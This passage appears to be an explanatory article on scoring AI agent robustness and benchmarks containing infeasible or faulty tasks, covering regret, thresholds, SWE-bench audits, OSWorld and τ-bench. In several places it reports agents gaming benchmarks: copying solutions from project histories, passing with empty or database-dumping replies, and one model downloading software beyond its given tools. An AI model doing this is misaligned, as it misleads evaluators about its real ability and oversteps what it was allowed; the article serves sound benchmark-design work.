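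The test also cannot show that HERA is better than its closest rival. HERA got three more abstentions and one more completion, but it passed two fewer pairs. It led clearly on the final training pool, with 86% correct abstentions against 76%, but 30 of those 50 pairs came from HERA's own rounds, so only HERA's scaffold had trained on them.

The scaffold also helped 19 other language models. All of them improved on both measures, with average gains of 15.3 percentage points in abstention and 12.5 in pairs passed, which is good evidence that the scaffold isn't tuned to the quirks of GPT-5.6-Luna. Results on feasible tasks were less consistent, with ten models completing more, six completing fewer and three staying the same. The extra steps roughly doubled the typical cost of a run, but GPT-5.6-Luna with the scaffold still matched GPT-6-Astra without it on pairs passed, at about 85% lower cost.

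Testing more models doesn't make up for having few tasks, because all 20 models faced the same 60 pairs. If those pairs happen to suit the scaffold, every model benefits. A test of this size can also miss rare failures. By the rule of three, an agent that abstained correctly on all 60 infeasible versions could still fail on up to about 5% of similar tasks.

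## Scoring robustness when some tasks have no good solution

In a matched pair, evaluators know which task is feasible and what the agent should do in each. Most robustness tests instead draw levels from a wide range, including some on which no policy can do well. How a test counts those levels can determine which of two agents looks better.

### Four measures compared

Suppose a test has three levels and a threshold of λ = −10, with numbers that follow the pattern of Lava World. A cautious agent jumps into the lava at once, regardless of where the goal is, while a searching agent keeps looking until it finds the goal or runs out of time.

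| | Best possible | Cautious agent | Searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on feasible level A | −3 | −15 | −6 |
| Return on feasible level B | −5 | −15 | −9 |
| Return on infeasible level C | −15 | −15 | −20 |
| Worst return, all levels | −15 | −15 | −20 |
| Worst return, feasible levels | −5 | −15 | −9 |
| Mean return, all levels | −7.7 | −15 | −11.7 |
| Maximum regret | 0 | 12 | 5 |

The cautious agent ranks higher only when agents are scored by their worst return over all levels. Level C determines that score, and the cautious agent does better there because it always gives up, which is a mistake on the other two levels.

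The worst return over feasible levels excludes level C and ranks the searching agent first. The agent's score of −9 is best compared with −5, the highest return any policy can get on level B. If the goal is hidden, a single policy that has to handle both feasible levels may not be able to reach −5.

The mean depends on the share of infeasible levels in the test. The searching agent averages −7.5 on the feasible levels and gets −20 on the infeasible one, so its mean falls below −15 once infeasible levels make up more than 60% of the test. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a perfect agent would average 0.027 on the independently drawn problems of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, while an agent that never succeeds would average 0.

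The share of solvable levels in training can also change which method looks best. In the same study, replay and ACCEL did far better than training on random levels when 2.7% of the levels were solvable, but training on random levels caught up when 83.4% were. A claim that one method produces more robust agents should therefore include the share of training levels that were solvable.

Calculating maximum regret requires knowing the best return on each level, but not sorting levels into feasible and infeasible. Maximum regret can also hide progress. The searching agent's largest regret comes from level C, so its maximum regret would still be 5 if it learned to play levels A and B perfectly. Levels that look alike to the agent, such as the two T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues, can have the same effect.

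The worst feasible return seems the most useful of the four for an agent that will meet only feasible levels after deployment. But it gives no credit for stopping early on an infeasible level. If the agent will meet such levels, the tester can report its regret on them separately. The searching agent's regret would be the 5 points it loses by searching level C to the end.

### Separating hard levels from bad luck

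An agent's lowest score across many levels partly measures luck, because the level with that score is often one where the agent had a bad run. Rutherford and colleagues deal with this by testing the agent twice. They draw 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and select the α% of levels on which it did worst. They then test it again on those levels and report the average solve rate from the second test only. The average over the worst α% of outcomes is called the conditional value at risk.

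The second run can make a large difference. Suppose an agent solves every level 90% of the time. In the first run, its solve rate on the worst 1% of levels would appear to be about 58% by chance alone. The second run would give about 90%.

Each agent has its own worst levels, so two agents with the same score may fail on different levels. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also count how many levels one method solves more often than the other.

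This procedure works only if a program can tell which levels are solvable, and a task in which a robot must run while being pushed at random has no map for the program to check.

### How Lanier and colleagues tested FARR

Lanier and colleagues chose environments in which they could work out the feasible set, so that they could test every method on the same feasible levels. In Lava World they calculated it exactly. For the three robots, which ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo, they had to estimate it:

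1. They chose 11 values between 0.01 and 10 for each of the two numbers, α and β, that set the distribution of pushes. This gave 121 settings.
2. For each setting, they trained seven policies from different random seeds on that setting alone.
3. They averaged the final returns of the seven policies and counted the setting as feasible if the average was at least λ.
4. They ran each method's agent for 100 episodes on every feasible setting and reported the lowest average return.

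Step 2 takes 847 training runs for each robot. Each run takes six or seven million steps, so labeling the test levels takes between five and six billion steps per robot. This was practical because the adversary controlled only two numbers. With ten numbers and 11 values for each, the grid would have about 26 billion settings.

Averaging the seven policies in step 3 is stricter than the definition of feasibility, which requires only that *some* policy reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold λ is 400, three of the policies reach 500 and four get stuck at 100. The average is 271, so the setting counts as infeasible even though three policies reach the threshold. Using the best policy's return would fit the definition better, provided that fresh episodes confirmed it. Lanier and colleagues do show how many of the seven policies reached the threshold on each setting, so readers can see which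 labels are doubtful.

The grid can also miss the hardest feasible setting. When α is 10, raising β from 0.01 to 1, the next value on the grid, reduces the average push from nearly full strength to about 82%. If the hardest feasible setting lies between those two β values, the test doesn't include it.

### How λ can reverse a ranking

To see how much the threshold matters, add a third agent to the example. This specialist heads straight for the place where the goal lies on level A and searches badly everywhere else, for returns of −4, −14 and −20. The worst returns over the feasible levels are then:

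| Threshold λ | Feasible levels | Cautious | Searching | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | A | −15 | −6 | **−4** |
| −10 | A and B | −15 | **−9** | −14 |
| −15 | A, B and C | **−15** | −20 | −20 |

Each agent comes first at one threshold, although the agents are the same in every row. A tester could make any of the three look the most robust by reporting only one row.

When the job's requirements determine λ, the result at that threshold matters most. But the requirement is often a rough guess, and results at several thresholds show whether the ranking depends on it. Producing them takes very little extra work, because once the tester has the best return and each agent's return on every setting, changing λ only changes which settings count. Lowering λ can only add settings, so an agent's score never rises as λ falls, and a plot of score against λ shows where the agent starts to fail.

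The robot experiments illustrate the risk of using a single threshold. On Hopper, testing only at λ = 600 would have missed FARR's advantage at 200 and 400. However, Lanier and colleagues trained FARR separately for each threshold, so their results don't show how an agent trained for 600 would perform at 400. Testing every agent at every threshold would measure this without further training.

Benchmarks with partial credit involve a similar choice. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a test of computer use with 108 long tasks, each graded on many weighted checkpoints. Its leaderboard gives both the share of tasks an agent completes in full and the average share of checkpoints it passes. Suppose a task has 20 equal checkpoints, one of which always fails. The task is infeasible if success requires passing every checkpoint, but feasible if it requires passing 95% of them. If a tenth of the tasks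 had such a fault, the highest possible score would be 90% for full completion and 99.5% for partial credit.

### Faulty tasks and the honest ceiling

Most agent benchmarks score each task only as pass or fail. If 8% of the tasks cannot be passed honestly, an honest agent can score at most 92%. An honest agent that passes 80% of all the tasks has passed about 87% of the tasks it could pass.

An agent that cheats or has memorised the answers can go above the ceiling. If f is the share of faulty tasks, h the agent's pass rate on sound tasks and c its pass rate on faulty ones, its score is

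(1 − f)h + fc.

With f = 8%, an honest agent that passes 90% of the sound tasks scores 82.8%, while an agent that passes only 88% of them but also half of the faulty ones scores 85.0%. NIST, the US standards agency, warned in 2025 that loopholes can penalise the models that follow the intent of the instructions most closely. It argued that an unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule.

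OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software projects, in 2024 after an unusually careful review in which three engineers checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that the instructions didn't mention. In 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the other seven had different faults.

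Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest agent could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. The 362 tasks outside the audit can evidently be passed, but some of their tests may be too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct repair.

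Many of the faulty tasks are not strictly impossible. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions never name. An agent that happens to choose that name can pass, so the task is feasible in the sense that some policy succeeds. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the instructions left out, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes. The ceiling of 83.6% therefore applies only to agents that don't recall or guess the missing details.

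OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation later in the year. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the tasks for review. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

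If all the broken tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the first review's count or 65.9% by the engineers', well below the 80.3% that a model had already scored. Part of the explanation is that some faults make a task easier, because tests that check too little let an incomplete repair pass. The first review found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers found it in 9.4%. Counting those tasks as passable raises the ceiling only to about 77% or 75%. So even if the best model passed all of them and every sound task, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, or 36 by the engineers' count.

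Some of those passes may be good guesses or copied solutions, and some of the labels may be wrong. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. An independent audit of the full set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, which would make the maximum score between 76% and 85%.

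Sound tasks can also become faulty after release. The original OSWorld benchmark tests agents on everyday computer tasks, some of which use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser no longer worked because the sites had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Epoch AI later reviewed the whole benchmark and found that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors and about 10% depended on live internet data.

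### When doing nothing earns a pass

Some benchmarks include infeasible tasks on purpose, to test whether agents decline them. These tasks don't lower the maximum achievable score, because declining counts as a pass, but an agent that does nothing can also get credit for them.

In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agent must refuse some requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checks whether the booking database is unchanged at the end. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline part and 6% of the shop part. An agent built on GPT-4o, which read the rules and tried to help, scored lower on the airline part, at 35%.

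Agents with very different abilities can therefore get the same total score. Suppose two agents both score 40% on a test in which 38% of the tasks are infeasible. One declines nearly everything, passing all the infeasible tasks and about 3% of the feasible ones. The other passes half of the infeasible tasks and about 34% of the feasible ones. Separate scores for the two kinds of task would show the difference, as would paired accuracy if each infeasible task had a feasible twin.

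*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes 30 infeasible tasks among its 369, or 8.1%. These come from real users' requests for features that the software had dropped or never had. An agent can end any task with a special action, FAIL, which declares it infeasible. The agent earns 1 point for this if the task is infeasible and 0 otherwise, so an agent that does nothing earns no credit.

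An agent that always chose FAIL would still score 8.1%. In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model and input format, and only five scored higher, the best at 12.24%. Scores have since risen, so this baseline matters less for the total, but it still matters on the infeasible tasks, where always choosing FAIL earns 100%.

Most of these problems would be caught by running a few trivial agents before releasing a benchmark, such as one that returns nothing, one that always declines, and one that lists every possible answer. The last kind also did well on τ-bench, where an agent that copied out the entire database passed the tasks that only require certain text to appear in the reply. Zhu and colleagues include comparisons with suitable baselines in a checklist for benchmark builders. When they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had tasks that were impossible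 or open to shortcuts, seven had unreliable grading, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

### Intended impossibilities that turn out to be possible

The label "infeasible" can be wrong. XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, spent about two months correcting more than 300 reported problems. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) acknowledges that the lab had marked some tasks as infeasible because it hadn't thought of every way to do them. One task asked for a custom background in a code editor. The editor has no adequate setting for this, but an agent can install an extension that does it. Other tasks were impossible in the expected program but possible with a second one. An agent that found such a solution would have scored 0, while one that gave up would have scored 1.

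Some of the repairs narrowed the instructions. Downloading an image is feasible on a computer with a web browser, but not inside the image editor GIMP. XLANG Lab added phrases such as "using only built-in features" to make the limits clear. Without them, an agent with internet access has many possible ways to complete a task. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download software packages for a task even though the test had given it no tool for running code.

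Showing that a task is impossible is easier when the agent can't add tools of its own. Cheng and colleagues therefore used only tasks with a fixed list of tools, then removed some of those tools. Some tasks were still feasible after the removal, so a fixed list leaves fewer routes to check, but the check is still necessary.

### Unsolved tasks

A benchmark may also contain tasks that no agent has solved but that nobody has shown to be impossible. Counting these as impossible would have been a serious mistake on OSWorld. In April 2024 the best agent completed just over 12% of the tasks, while people who had not used the software before completed 72%. By July 2025 the best agent was completing 61%. The repairs to the benchmark may explain part of that rise, but they can't plausibly explain most of it.

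Several agents can fail a task for the same reason, so a shared failure is not much stronger evidence that the task is infeasible than a single agent's failure. *Instruction Agent* (2025) found that three of the best open-source agents available in May 2025 had all failed the same 130 of the 369 OSWorld tasks. The researchers drew 20 at random and recorded a human demonstration for each, which suggests that most of the 130 were possible but too hard for those agents.

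A benchmark builder can count a task as impossible only for a reason that applies to every agent, such as two tests that require different outputs for the same input. One honest success by a person, an agent or a reference solution is enough to count a task as feasible. All other tasks are unresolved, and the builder can account for them by reporting the score as a range. Suppose a benchmark has 80 tasks known to be feasible, 8 known to be impossible and 12 unresolved, and an agent passes 68 of the 80. Its pass rate on feasible tasks is 85% if the 12 are all impossible and 74% if they are all feasible.

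*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), a comparison of training methods for four-legged robots, uses a simpler rule, counting a level as solvable if any training run of any method succeeds on it at least once. The test has two passes. Successes in one pass determine which levels count, the other pass provides the scores, and then the two swap roles. A lucky success can therefore make a level count without also raising that agent's score.

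This rule needs no separate training runs to label the levels, but it leaves out levels that are feasible but too hard for every method in the comparison. It also makes each agent's score depend on which other agents are compared. In the example with 12 unsolved tasks, the agent scores 85% under this rule. If a stronger agent later solves six of those tasks, the first agent's score drops to 79%, although its behaviour is the same. Scores from different years are comparable only if the tester recalculates the old scores on the new set of tasks or keeps the old set for comparison.

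Unsolved tasks need new attempts as agents improve, and someone has to check that any pass is legitimate and doesn't rely on a memorised answer. Feasible tasks need retesting too. One OSWorld task relied on exporting results from the website speedtest.net, but the site later removed the export option. XLANG Lab now marks tasks that such changes could affect.
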